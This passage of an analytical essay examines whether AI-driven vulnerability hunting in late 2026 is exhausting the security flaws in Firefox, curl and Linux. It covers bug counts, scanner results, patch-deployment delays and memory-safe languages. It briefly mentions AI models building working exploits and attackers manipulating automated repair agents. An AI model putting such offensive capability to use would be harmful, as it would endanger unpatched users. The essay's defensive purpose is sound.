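Early in May, two weeks after Holley had written that the zero-days were numbered, Mozilla said Firefox still had hidden bugs to find. The later counts are hard to compare with April's, because Mozilla changed both its counting and its release schedule. It used to group bugs found by its own staff under shared entries in the CVE catalogue, and three such entries covered 316 bugs in April's main release, Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox ESR 140.15* (2026), an advisory of 1 September for the long-support edition, still has two grouped entries of unstated size among its eleven. By 13 October, Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) was listing every internally found bug separately. Firefox had meanwhile moved to a new release every two weeks.

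Antipov (2026), in the Russian-language *Mozilla Counted 76 Vulnerabilities in Firefox*, reported 76 entries at the end of September. On 27 October, Firefox 159 fixed 167, according to Security NEXT's Japanese report on the release (2026). The new counting may explain part of that increase. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, since vendors don't have to assign CVEs to flaws they discover themselves.

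The October figure is useful because, like April's, it comes close to counting single bugs. If 167 bugs is typical for two weeks, Mozilla was fixing about 360 security bugs a month in the autumn, not far below April's 423 and at least twelve times the 2025 rate. One release can't establish a trend, but this one gives no sign that Firefox was nearly out of flaws.

The severity of the bugs had hardly changed either. Mozilla rated 108 of the 167 (65%) high, 52 moderate and 7 low, compared with 66% high among the 271 from April. If the dangerous bugs had been found and fixed first, this share should have fallen, though Mozilla's ratings depend on symptoms and are a poor measure of how hard a bug is to exploit.

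New searchers also found some of the autumn's bugs. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model found 81 flaws in Firefox and suggested repairs. Putting 271 and 81 into Geer's formula gives a total of 387 flaws, fewer than Mozilla fixed in April alone. The formula fails here because GPT-6 Cyber is a different model from Mythos Preview, and because Mozilla spent months fixing other bugs and adding new code between the two searches.

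### curl

curl is a program and code library that transfers data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at roughly thirty billion, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. It has only about 176,000 lines of code, and few programs have had as much scrutiny. Stenberg publishes unusually detailed records, so curl offers the best public data on whether a program is running out of flaws.

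In April, Stenberg's essay *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026) proposed measuring the age of flaws when they are found and the number of bugs left to fix, however one counts them. If tools can find nearly every flaw, both measures should fall, and soon only recent flaws should turn up because the old ones will be gone. Neither measure had begun to fall, and Stenberg concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs.

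The age of curl flaws when reported had not changed much by the summer of 2026. Stenberg's *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025) put the median at about six years and the average at about eight. Stenberg's newsletter of 26 June 2026 gives much the same figures, and that week's release fixed the oldest curl flaw yet reported, which dated from March 2001. The median fell slightly with that release, so most of its flaws must have been younger than the previous median. But the overall median changes slowly, because with about 200 flaws on record, even 24 newly introduced ones would move it by only twelve places in the ranking. The median age of each new batch would show a change much sooner.

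The rate of bugfixes in curl fell and then rose. The totals Stenberg publishes with each release work out to about 5.8 fixes a day in the seven weeks before the April release, 4.7 a day before the June release and 4.3 a day before the September release. In the autumn, the developers fixed a little over 200 bugs in just over three weeks, or about nine a day. Holidays probably contributed to the low summer figure.

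#### One flaw in May, 81 by November

On 6 May, Stenberg received the results of a scan with Mythos Preview. According to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the last was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities.

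Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier tools. They had led to 200 to 300 bugfixes in the previous eight to ten months, but, as he noted, the first tools had many more easy bugs to find. The comparison therefore can't show which tool is better. One might have taken the short list as a sign that curl was nearly clean, and Stenberg did write that new bugs were slowly becoming harder to find. He also expected more, and they came quickly:

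| curl release | Weeks since the previous release | Flaws fixed | Flaws per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | 7 | 8 | 1.1 |
| 24 June | 8 | 18 | 2.3 |
| 2 September | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 14 October | 6 | 24 | 4.0 |
| 9 December (planned) | 8 | 19 | 2.4 |

June's 18 curl flaws were a record for one release until October's 24, which equalled the pre-2026 record for a whole year. Stenberg (2026) had announced 22 for October in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, and two more were added before the release, according to his newsletter of 16 October.

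The curl project's forecasts for the year kept turning out too low. Stenberg expected about 50 flaws in April, and the forecast rose to 55 in late May and more than 70 in Stenberg's 12 June newsletter. By 18 September, with 45 published and at least 20 on the way, Stenberg wondered whether the total would stay below 80. It reached 81 in mid-November, including some confirmed but not yet published. Geer's rough figure of 400 vulnerabilities per million lines of new code would give about 70 for a program of curl's size, but developers and searchers had already removed well over a hundred from curl in earlier years.

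#### An empty list

The clearest lesson about saturation came from curl. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's tool Codex Security showed an empty list. The company AISLE then ran its own AI system on the same code, and the next day Stenberg posted the score as "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29". AISLE's *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that curl's team quickly accepted six of the 29 reports as vulnerabilities, all of low severity.

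Fort works for AISLE and is advertising its product, but Stenberg published the empty lists before AISLE sent in its results, and curl's own team judged the reports. If Mythos had independently had a 40% chance of finding each of the six flaws, it would have missed all six only about 5% of the time, so its real chance of finding flaws like these, used as Stenberg used it, was probably lower. The empty lists showed that one way of searching had reached its limit, but curl still had flaws that others could find.

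Three weeks later, on 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported the most serious flaw of the year after a search with OSS Scanner, the company's new service for checking important open-source programs. The flaw affects uploads to a malicious server. curl frees a piece of memory but keeps its address, and if the server's data then fills that memory, curl can end up running the attacker's code. Stenberg thinks a successful attack would be extremely difficult, since the upload must be about the right size and curl must allocate memory in a particular pattern. The team rated the flaw high severity, a rating it had given only twice since 2021, and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Anthropic does not say which model OSS Scanner uses, so it is unclear whether the discovery was due to a better model, a better way of using the old one, or luck.

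#### More searchers, a pause and a higher bar

Curl's numbers rose partly because more people were searching for flaws. In May, Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026) put the rate of security reports at four to five times that of 2024. On 14 May, the team received 18 reports within 24 hours, which Stenberg compared with two months' worth in 2024. AISLE's *AISLE Discovers 6 CVEs in curl, Including Oldest Issue Ever* (2026) attributes the wave of reports to Stenberg's post about Mythos. This is plausible, because a famous program in which a famous model found only one flaw is an attractive target. If so, a report of few flaws can itself lead people to find more.

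A single company also had a large effect on curl's totals. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) credits AISLE with 35 published flaws over about a year, more than any other group or person has found. Six of them were in June's release, six in September's and 18 in October's. Excluding AISLE's reports, those three releases fixed 12, 3 and 6 flaws, which looks more like a decline than a rise. Curl's record October therefore depended heavily on AISLE's decision to keep looking, although others might have found some of the same flaws.

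A simpler explanation for the low September figure is that the curl team accepted no vulnerability reports in July, to give its exhausted maintainers a rest. The flaws stayed in the code, and people could report them later. Averaging the September and October releases gives 33 flaws in 16 weeks, or 2.1 a week, close to June's rate.

Since the autumn, the team has also been changing what it counts as a vulnerability. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg complained that AI models were finding strange combinations of options that no real application would use, and said he aimed to reject more reports of problems that hurt nobody. From 26 October, the team asked people to report minor flaws publicly instead of privately. It is also gradually raising the standard for a "low" vulnerability. Some problems that would have counted in the spring are now classed as ordinary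 bugs, so the vulnerability count could fall even if the code stayed the same.

The stricter standard makes November's results hard to interpret. On 5 November, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all low severity. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining report was wrong, since its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. The 11% confirmation rate is lower than the spring's 15% to 16%. Scarcer real flaws may explain some of the drop, but the stricter standard would also lower the rate, as would the scanner's tendency to label ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities.

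There are other signs of a slowdown. Around 20 October, about ten reports were arriving each day, and by 24 October the team had confirmed 13 flaws for the next release, according to Stenberg's newsletter of that date. The total was 18 on 14 November, after OSS Scanner added five, and 19 on 5 December. So all other searches added only about one flaw in six weeks. In the week to 21 November, the team received eight reports and confirmed none.

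In the first week of December, OSS Scanner delivered another 25 findings. All were rated low, and the team put them off until after the release. If the two scans were equally good, and developers had fixed everything the first one found, Geer's formula would give a total of 45² / (45 − 25), or about 101 findings, with 31 still to come. Those conditions don't quite hold, because eleven of the first batch were still unrepaired on 18 November and Anthropic may have changed the model. Most of the findings would also be ordinary bugs. Still, a drop from 45 to 25 is what one would expect if a method were using up the flaws it can find.

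In June, Stenberg was convinced that the flood would end some day, but didn't know whether that would take six months or four years. By October, he saw no end to it in the coming months. The severity of the remaining flaws may matter more to attackers than their number. Nearly all the recent curl flaws are minor, which fits the idea that a well-searched program runs out of serious flaws long before it runs out of trivial ones. October's serious flaw shows that curl had not quite run out of serious ones.

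### Linux

The Linux kernel is far larger than curl, with tens of millions of lines of code, and researchers have used it to compare ways of searching. At the Black Hat security conference in the summer of 2026, Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University described work with undergraduate students. They took as their benchmark a Washington Post report that Mythos had discovered 479 vulnerabilities in the kernel. WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, gives the results of their attempts to match it:

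- With older GPT models, the team found around 300 vulnerabilities.
- The team put the gap down to the way Anthropic organised the search. It built a similar workflow around three GPT models and found around 600.
- It then trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities, and found approximately 1,000.

A team using older models found more than twice as many flaws as the benchmark, so the best model's results can't be treated as the total. This also complicates Sanfilippo's view that a model's intelligence becomes the limit. The workflow and the training on known flaws together more than tripled the team's count, and the workflow didn't require a better model. AISLE's success with curl supports the same conclusion, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, said he was seeing the same pattern in AISLE's work on Linux.

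The three numbers can't show whether the flaws are running out, because the team improved its search between attempts and most of the flaws were still in the kernel when the next attempt began. The team could have got the same numbers from a program with a fixed stock of 1,100 flaws or 100,000. Geer's formula requires the second search to resemble the first, but the team was trying to make it different.

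The kernel's developers had not confirmed all 1,000 findings either. The Arizona State team found flaws faster than it could report them, since a proper report includes detailed research and a proposed repair. If the kernel's developers accepted findings at the rates curl's team accepted reports from OSS Scanner and AISLE, 1,000 findings would become between 110 and 210 vulnerabilities. This is only an indication of how much developers' review can reduce the count, because Arizona State's findings may well have been more reliable and the kernel's developers have their own rules about what counts as a vulnerability.

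EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and developed 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user greater powers over the machine. Reproducing known flaws doesn't show how many unknown ones are left. But if most of the exploits came from those 1,724 flaws, Geer's old assumption that only 0.5% of vulnerabilities lead to an exploit that somebody uses may need revising.

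### A hundred thousand entries

The number of CVEs for 2026 passed 100,000 in November, more than twice the total of about 48,000 for all of 2025. This increase does not by itself prove that software has a practically endless supply of flaws.

Much of the growth comes from searching more software, searching it harder and counting differently. Under the rules Mozilla adopted in the autumn, the three bundles in Firefox 150 would have become 316 entries. Microsoft's monthly totals also depend on what is counted. WeLiveSecurity counts 118 CVEs in May's update and 571 in June's, but only 208 of June's were direct Microsoft CVEs. The catalogue also combines flaws from thousands of programs, some of which nobody had searched seriously before. If 10,000 programs held 50 flaws each and searchers found 100,000 in a year, four-fifths of the flaws would remain. The searchers could have reached that total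 by finding 10 flaws in every program or all 50 in 2,000 of them.

None of these records could refute the premise that a given program holds a finite number of flaws, because the code keeps changing. Firefox puts out a new version every two weeks, and curl's developers make about eleven changes a day. The records do show that Firefox had at least 423 security bugs to fix in the spring, and curl at least 81 over the year.

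The overlap between searches would give a better estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose one search finds 60 flaws and a second, independent one finds 50, of which ten are among the first 60. The second search found a sixth of the first one's flaws. If it also found a sixth of all the others, the program has 50 × 6 = 300 flaws. Unlike Geer's formula, this method doesn't require the two searches to be equally good, or anyone to repair the code in between. The estimate is too low when both searches find the same easy flaws, as two copies of one AI model would tend to.

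Maintainers already have much of the data needed to estimate how many flaws are left in a program. Stenberg noted in April that curl was receiving very detailed duplicate reports, and Mozilla's system routinely discards duplicates. If projects also published the duplicates and recorded which tool found each flaw, outsiders could make this estimate for a particular version.

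## New code, slow repairs and unpatched machines

Developers kept adding code to Firefox and curl throughout 2026 while others searched it for flaws. Whether such a program ever runs out of flaws depends on how fast developers introduce new ones and how fast they remove them. A repair protects people only once it is installed on their machines.

### New flaws against repairs

Suppose that developers remove 20% of a program's flaws each month, while new code adds 30. If the program starts with 1,000 flaws, they remove 200 in the first month and add 30, which leaves 830. If it starts with 100, they remove 20 and add 30, which leaves 110. The number heads for 150, where removals equal additions, whatever its starting size:

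| Months passed | Program that starts with 1,000 flaws | Program that starts with none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 6 | 373 | 111 |
| 12 | 208 | 140 |
| 24 | 154 | 149 |

If developers add *a* flaws a month and remove a share *r* of the existing flaws each month, the number of flaws settles at *a* / *r*. With 30 new flaws a month and a removal share of 0.2, that is 150. If AI doubles both the amount of new code and the share of flaws that developers remove, the number settles at 60 / 0.4, which is still 150. Defenders could use up the finite stock of flaws in a program that no longer changes, but in a growing program the number left depends on how fast flaws are added relative to how fast they are removed. As in the armour race, defenders have to keep improving just to stay where they are.

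Unlike a navy facing a bigger gun, defenders have some control over both sides of the ratio. If they stopped adding code, the number of flaws would fall from 150 to below one after 23 months. They can also search new code before releasing it, as Buterin expected them to. A check that catches 90% of new flaws before release cuts the inflow from 30 to 3, and the total number of flaws then settles at 15.

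If the ratio is low enough, a program has no flaws much of the time. If a new flaw arrives at random about once every ten months, and developers have a 50% chance each month of finding any given flaw, the program contains 0.2 flaws on average and none about 82% of the time. Its defenders run out of bugs to fix, but only until the next one arrives.

A flaw in the first example survives five months on average, so 150 is also the monthly inflow multiplied by the average lifetime. The same rule gives a rough estimate for curl. By September 2026, Stenberg had counted 215 security fixes in just under 30 years, and the average flaw was about eight years old when somebody reported it. On an average day in its history, curl therefore contained about 58 flaws that have since been found, plus an unknown number of undiscovered ones.

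### Flaws in AI-written code

Google reports that AI agents generate 75% of its new code, so the number of new flaws increasingly depends on how often AI makes mistakes. In a laboratory test, *Broken by Default* (2026) gave seven models 500 programming prompts each and found flaws in 55.8% of the results on average. The rate ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. Tasks involving integer arithmetic had the highest rate, at 87%. All seven models are old by the standards of late 2026. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites another test in which 45% of samples failed.

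Flaw rates are lower in AI-generated code that people chose to keep. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, examined 7,703 files in public projects that credited an AI tool, mostly ChatGPT, and found no identifiable flaw in 87.9% of them. The result doesn't show whether human programmers would have done better.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, compared code whose comments credited AI with code of similar length from the same project, in the same language, written before the project's first known use of AI. An automatic scanner raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were practically equal, at 0.514 and 0.52. Many alerts aren't real flaws, and programmers who openly credit AI may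 check its work more carefully than others do.

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) instead had AI models write new versions of human-written functions from their descriptions, which gave 787,562 pairs. The AI versions had more security problems, and more severe ones, in Python and Java, but fewer severe memory problems in C. Mao and colleagues found roughly the reverse, with more high-risk alerts for AI code in C and fewer in Python and Java. The two teams used different scanners, and Improta and colleagues tested code straight from the model, while developers had selected and often edited the code in Mao's sample. These inconsistent results make it hard to defend any general claim that AI code is safer or less safe than human code.

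The amount of code may matter more than the number of flaws per line. If AI code has as many flaws per line as human code, a team that uses AI to write code three times as fast also adds flaws three times as fast. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone expect AI review to eventually reduce the number of bugs per line, but they take no position on whether faster writing will outweigh this.

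Researchers have traced few published vulnerabilities to AI-written code so far. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* found 78 between May 2025 and late March 2026, after scanning 46,831 security advisories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports a rise from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The true number is probably much higher, because only 24% of the advisories came with a fix and AI often leaves no trace in the code it writes.

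### Old flaws as templates for new ones

The inflow of new flaws also depends on how many a program already has. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested this with coding agents, AI systems that explore a project and edit its files. They took real C and C++ projects, cut out a piece of code where people had once made a memory error, and asked the agent to write the missing piece. In one version of each task, similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check, and in the other it did not. The team then ran the completed program on an input known to trigger the original error.

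OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the error in 91% of its attempts when the nearby code was secure, but in only 42% when it was insecure. Across five models, the average difference was 35.4 percentage points. When told to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time. Telling them not to copy bugs from existing code helped, but didn't solve the problem.

Sun and colleagues chose places where a similar mistake was easy to copy, so 42% is not a typical success rate. In a second experiment, the agents wrote whole web applications that did not depend on the code around them, and the average difference was only 7.8 points. But copying makes a backlog of flaws more harmful. Suppose that the program in the first example gains 30 new flaws a month plus one for every 20 it already has. The number then settles at 30 / (0.20 − 0.05), or 200 instead of 150. If the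 program gained one for every five it already had, copying would add flaws as fast as repairs removed them, and the number would grow without limit. Removing old flaws also makes new code safer, because there are fewer mistakes to copy.

Developers remove many of the problems that AI introduces. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked problems from 302,600 AI-written changes to public projects and found that 22.7% were still there in the latest version. Most concerned style or maintenance, and the team didn't compare them with problems in human-written code. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that flaws introduced by AI last longer when people review the changes superficially.

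### Faulty repairs and code nobody can follow

A repair can add a new flaw. If one repair in ten does so, removing 20% of the flaws each month reduces their number by only 18%, and the program settles at 167 flaws instead of 150. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), a study of changes that AI agents propose to open-source projects, warns that an agent may not know what a particular system requires and may therefore write a patch with a subtle error that weakens security. For example, the AI report on curl suggested a fix that would have created the flaw the report described, though curl's developers caught it.

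Mozilla warns in its essay that if AI writes code people can't follow, bugs may become more complex at least as fast as AI gets better at finding them. The share of flaws that developers remove each month could then stop rising even as their tools improve.

*Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026) discusses programs that AI writes on demand for one user, such as a spreadsheet that the user deletes after use. Schneier wrote in April that such programs were generally full of vulnerabilities, partly because the people ordering them don't understand security. But a flaw disappears when the user deletes the program, and outsiders usually can't get a copy of the code to study. Neither protection lasts if people keep the program for years or upload it to a shared library.

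Schneier also imagines a "self-healing network", in which AI agents continuously search all the software on a network and repair the flaws they find. In the model, this would shorten the lifetime of every flaw, including those in programs whose makers have lost interest. Customers would need the right to change software they have bought, which raises questions about compatibility and who is liable if a change goes wrong. Schneier is less confident that AI can repair flaws than that it can find them, because repair requires understanding the whole system. Attackers might also manipulate the agents and use their ability to rewrite software as a powerful new way into the network.

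### The people who make the repairs

A fixed removal rate of 20% assumes that developers make more repairs when there are more flaws. A small team can't always do that. If 30 new flaws appear each month and the team can repair only 25, the number of unrepaired flaws grows by five a month and never levels off.

In May 2026, curl's team was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025. For each real flaw, someone has to verify the report, judge how serious the flaw is, write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code and explain it to the public. Stenberg usually worked on curl for 50 hours a week, including late nights. He was now working longer and spending almost every day on security reports, and his wife raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

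During the pause in July, the maintainers went back to reviewing new features and filling gaps in the documentation. The rules for organisations that issue CVEs require a response to some critical flaws within 72 hours. The team accepted the risk of missing that deadline, and no such flaws came up. Paying customers could still get support, but the pause did not prompt any company to sign up for it. Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, but he did not yet know whether it had given attackers an advantage.

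Large companies can hire more people, but they also have to choose what to fix first. ProPublica, citing internal documents, reports that Microsoft started with the Mythos-discovered flaws it considered most dangerous and planned to get to the "moderate" ones eventually. The documents didn't mention low-severity flaws. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July release alone, and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch bugs that Mythos had found. It also notes that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs in November that the surge in AI-prompted patches had peaked.

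### From a published patch to a patched machine

Thousands of Windows applications use curl's code library, and many install their own copy. When an American power company found an outdated copy on a machine and asked curl's developers to upgrade it, Stenberg had to refuse. Only whoever built that copy could safely replace it, so the company first had to work out which application had installed it. After Heartbleed, the makers of firewalls and industrial control systems had to rebuild and test their own products before customers could install the repair. This work took weeks, and products whose makers had gone out of business never received a repair.

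Many organisations are slow to install patches. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. In 2017 the WannaCry attack hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, although Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. The same year, the American credit agency Equifax patched most of its systems within days of a warning but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it two months later and stole the records of about 148 million people.

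A patch can make matters worse for machines that haven't installed it, because it shows attackers where to look. Before the payslip website's maker releases the missing ownership check, an attacker has to search the whole program. Afterwards, the attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. The comparison may also prompt the attacker to look for similar mistakes the maker missed, such as a missing check in the phone app. AI makes this faster because it can read the changes and help turn them into an exploit. Murphy and Stone report that one of them used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, to exploit several serious known flaws within hours.

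A patch therefore lowers the risk for those who install it and raises it for everyone else. Suppose that attackers break into 1% of a million vulnerable machines each month before the patch, and into 10% of the unpatched machines each month after it. They break into 10,000 machines a month before the patch, and fewer afterwards only if more than 900,000 machines have been patched. The benefit of a patch thus depends heavily on how fast people install it. This isn't a good argument for keeping flaws secret, since attackers with AI may find them anyway.

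Attackers are also getting faster. The security company VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's entry in the CVE catalogue and its first use by attackers fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026 (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*). If the number of unpatched machines halves every two weeks, about 2,600 out of a million are still exposed after 120 days and about 19,000 after 80, which gives the faster attackers about seven times as many targets.

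Some start much sooner than that. CrowdStrike, another security company, found that when attackers used publicly available demonstration code, 88% of the attacks came within 48 hours of its release. At the installation rate in the example, about 906,000 of the million machines would still be unpatched two days after the patch came out. But according to a count that Lichtenberg cites, the group of flaws flagged for urgent patching had not grown much in 2026, even though the total number of CVEs had more than doubled. Organisations that can't install every patch may therefore still be able to install the most important ones.

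### Patches that break things

Organisations often delay patches because an update can stop a system from working. If each patch has a 0.1% chance of breaking something important, a company that installs 100 in a month has about a 10% chance of at least one failure, and one that installs 1,000 has a 63% chance. The larger number is realistic for a company that uses a lot of Microsoft software, since The Stack reports that Microsoft released nearly 1,000 fixes in its September monthly update.

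A series of failures in November 2026 made this risk a public issue. Microsoft 365, an email and office service, went down for nearly 24 hours. The Federal Aviation Administration stopped all departures in the United States for more than four hours. Within days, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency also had problems. Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that the country was under systemic attack and said patching vulnerabilities can cause short-term disruption.

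The link between the outages and security patches is weaker than this suggests. Microsoft traced its failure to a bug in a July update, and Apple blamed a faulty internal update, but Lichtenberg doesn't say that either update was meant to fix a vulnerability. Chase blamed a software bug. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the FAA's problems began when workers replaced copper wire with fibre-optic cable, which flooded an older system with data. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained the outages.

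Even so, the outages give organisations a reason to test updates for longer, which leaves their machines exposed for longer. AI could shorten the testing, and Schneier suggests having it try each patch on an artificial copy of the customer's system.

### Organisations that defend late

In August 2025, Murphy and Stone described what they call trailing-edge organisations, which rely on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. Such organisations often escape attack because skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets. If an attack on a small firm takes $5,000 of skilled work and brings in $2,000 on average, criminals have no reason to attempt it. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the firm becomes worth attacking even though its software has not changed.

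Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attacks cheaper in this way and to let people with little technical knowledge carry them out. They also expect investigators to have more trouble tracing attackers, because AI can write new tools for each attack and operate at any hour. Waiting for an attack before spending more on security would become much riskier, because if many firms were attacked at once, they would compete for the same few security specialists. Improvement can also be slow, as it was at Equifax, where an audit years before the break-in had recommended automatic patching and a complete list of the company's machines. AI could now help to compile such a list, but somebody still has to pay for it and connect it to the company's systems.

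Some writers use the term "dual-use gap" for the growing distance between the good and the harm that the same AI abilities can do. If AI makes attackers and defenders ten times more effective, the two gains don't cancel out for an organisation that gets no help with its defence. A large software maker may find and patch a flaw before any attacker finds it, but a school that hasn't installed the patch is still exposed. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which defenders eventually gain the advantage by finding nearly every flaw, doesn't cover that school's situation, because it treats a flaw as closed once the defender has found it.

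Automatic updates and central hosting can shrink this gap, because customers don't have to install patches themselves. If the maker of the payslip website runs it for all four hundred client firms, one repair protects every firm, including those with no security staff. Murphy and Stone acknowledge that the security spending of companies such as Apple and Google already benefits people who use their devices or host services with them. But many organisations also run software written specially for them, which no outside company updates. Many older internet-connected devices also have no security team to maintain them, and Schneier notes that some can't be patched at all.

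With central hosting, a single faulty update can also affect every customer, as Microsoft's worldwide outage did. A provider can reduce this risk by installing an update on 1% of its machines first and watching for problems, but the other 99% then stay vulnerable for longer.

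## Removing whole kinds of flaw and proving their absence

Developers who repair flaws one at a time have to find each one, and a colleague can add another the next day. They can instead change the language, the tools or the design so that a whole kind of flaw can no longer occur. On the payslip website, a programmer who adds the missing ownership check to each existing page must remember to add it to every new page. But if pages can get payslips only through a single function that checks who is asking, a new page is safe from this flaw even if its author never thinks about security.

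In July 2026, Alex Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, argued in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* that repairing flaws one at a time can't keep up. Gaynor uses "vulnpocalypse" for what happens when a new technique reveals far more flaws than anyone thought existed, and the usual process of sorting and repairing them breaks down. Fuzzing once did this to programs that read complicated formats, and AI is now doing it to software in general.

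Gaynor's example is an old web application of a few hundred thousand lines. It built its database commands by inserting visitors' text directly into them, so a visitor who typed part of a command could make the database carry it out. Every command built this way had this flaw, known as SQL injection. Gaynor's team wrote a function, SQLExecute, that takes the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. The team then moved every command over to it, often with search-and-replace, and added an automatic check that rejected any new code that didn't use it. This removed thousands of flaws in a week or two, and they didn't come back. If reviewers had instead gone through 3,000 flawed commands one by one and overlooked 1%, 30 would have remained.

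Such a change also reduces the number of new flaws. In the earlier example, with 30 new flaws a month and 20% of existing flaws removed each month, the total settled at 150. If the change prevented two-thirds of the new flaws, the total would settle at 50.

Gaynor advises even a team that has more reports than it can handle to make large technical changes in small steps, and to accept that some individual repairs will take longer. That advice is uncomfortable because attackers can exploit a known flaw within hours. Gaynor concedes that not every flaw has a neat general remedy, but says there is one for six of the ten most common causes of the flaws attackers were known to have exploited in 2025, including the top three.

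### Memory errors

Memory errors are the best-known candidates for this treatment. In C and C++, programmers must make sure that a program stays within the memory set aside for a piece of data, and stops using that memory once it has given it back. Heartbleed let a server read past the end of a message into the memory beyond it. The serious curl flaw that Luna Tong reported in September came from using memory after giving it back.

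A memory-safe language rules out most such errors. If a table has 64 cells and the program tries to read the 70th, the program stops instead of reading data stored beyond the table. Java stops a program from using memory it has already given back by keeping each piece of data until no part of the program refers to it. Rust gives each piece of data a single owner. Its compiler, which translates the programmer's text into machine instructions, rejects any program that might use the data after the owner has released it. A failed check can still crash the program, so an attacker may be able to take it offline. The payslip website would still leak salaries if it were written in Rust, because its flaw has nothing to do with memory.

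Around 2019, Google began to favour memory-safe languages for new parts of Android, its phone operating system. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities that year and 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024). Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that the share fell below 20% in 2025. If the number of other flaws had stayed the same, a fall from 76% to 20% would mean a 92% drop in memory errors, from 76 to 6 for every 24 other flaws.

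Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024, and Google explains the decline in memory errors by the age of that code. If flaws survive for L years on average and disappear at a constant rate, the share left after t years is e^(−t/L). Google puts L at 2.5 years for its own projects, so five-year-old code has about 7.4 (e^2) times fewer flaws per line than new code. Once programmers stop adding memory errors, the number left falls even if nobody rewrites the old code.

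This curve is probably too optimistic, because it is based on flaws that people had found, and the longest-lived ones may still have been hidden. If L is 2.5 years, only about one flaw in 3,000 should survive for 20 years, yet Mythos Preview found a 20-year-old bug in Firefox.

Android contains about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory vulnerability. Developers fixed it before release. Vander Stoep compares this rate, 0.2 per million lines, with about 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code. A single flaw is a weak basis for a ratio, and people have had less time to find flaws in the Rust code. The flaw was in a block marked "unsafe", where programmers may do things the compiler can't check. Such blocks make up about 4% of the Rust code. Android's memory manager would have turned the error into a crash.

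### Why curl's figures look so different

Stenberg judges that a memory-safe language such as Rust would probably have prevented only 14 (17.3%) of the 81 flaws confirmed in curl in 2026.

This is consistent with Google's figures. Android's share is low because its developers changed languages and so avoided errors that would otherwise have been counted. Curl's 17.3% is an estimate of what its developers would have gained by changing. They still write in C, but they have removed some kinds of mistake. *Writing C for curl* (2025) describes automatic checks that reject code using certain error-prone C functions, and a shared set of functions for handling memory that grows, with a maximum size set for each use. The shared functions replaced several separate versions in which the developers had made repeated mistakes.

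The share also depends on which flaws people look for and find. By December 2023, curl had 150 published flaws, of which 61, or about 41%, were memory errors and other mistakes that C allows, according to Stenberg's *Making it harder to do wrong* (2023). That was about 2.4 such mistakes a year over 25 years. In 2026 the team confirmed 14 in under eleven months, about six times that rate. The share still fell, because the rate of finding other flaws rose even more.

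Shares also count minor and dangerous flaws equally. Of the 43 flaws that curl's team had rated high or critical by 2023, 22 (51%) were C mistakes. September's serious flaw fits this pattern. Switching to Rust might therefore prevent a small part of curl's flaws overall but a much larger part of the most serious ones.

### Old code that nobody can rewrite

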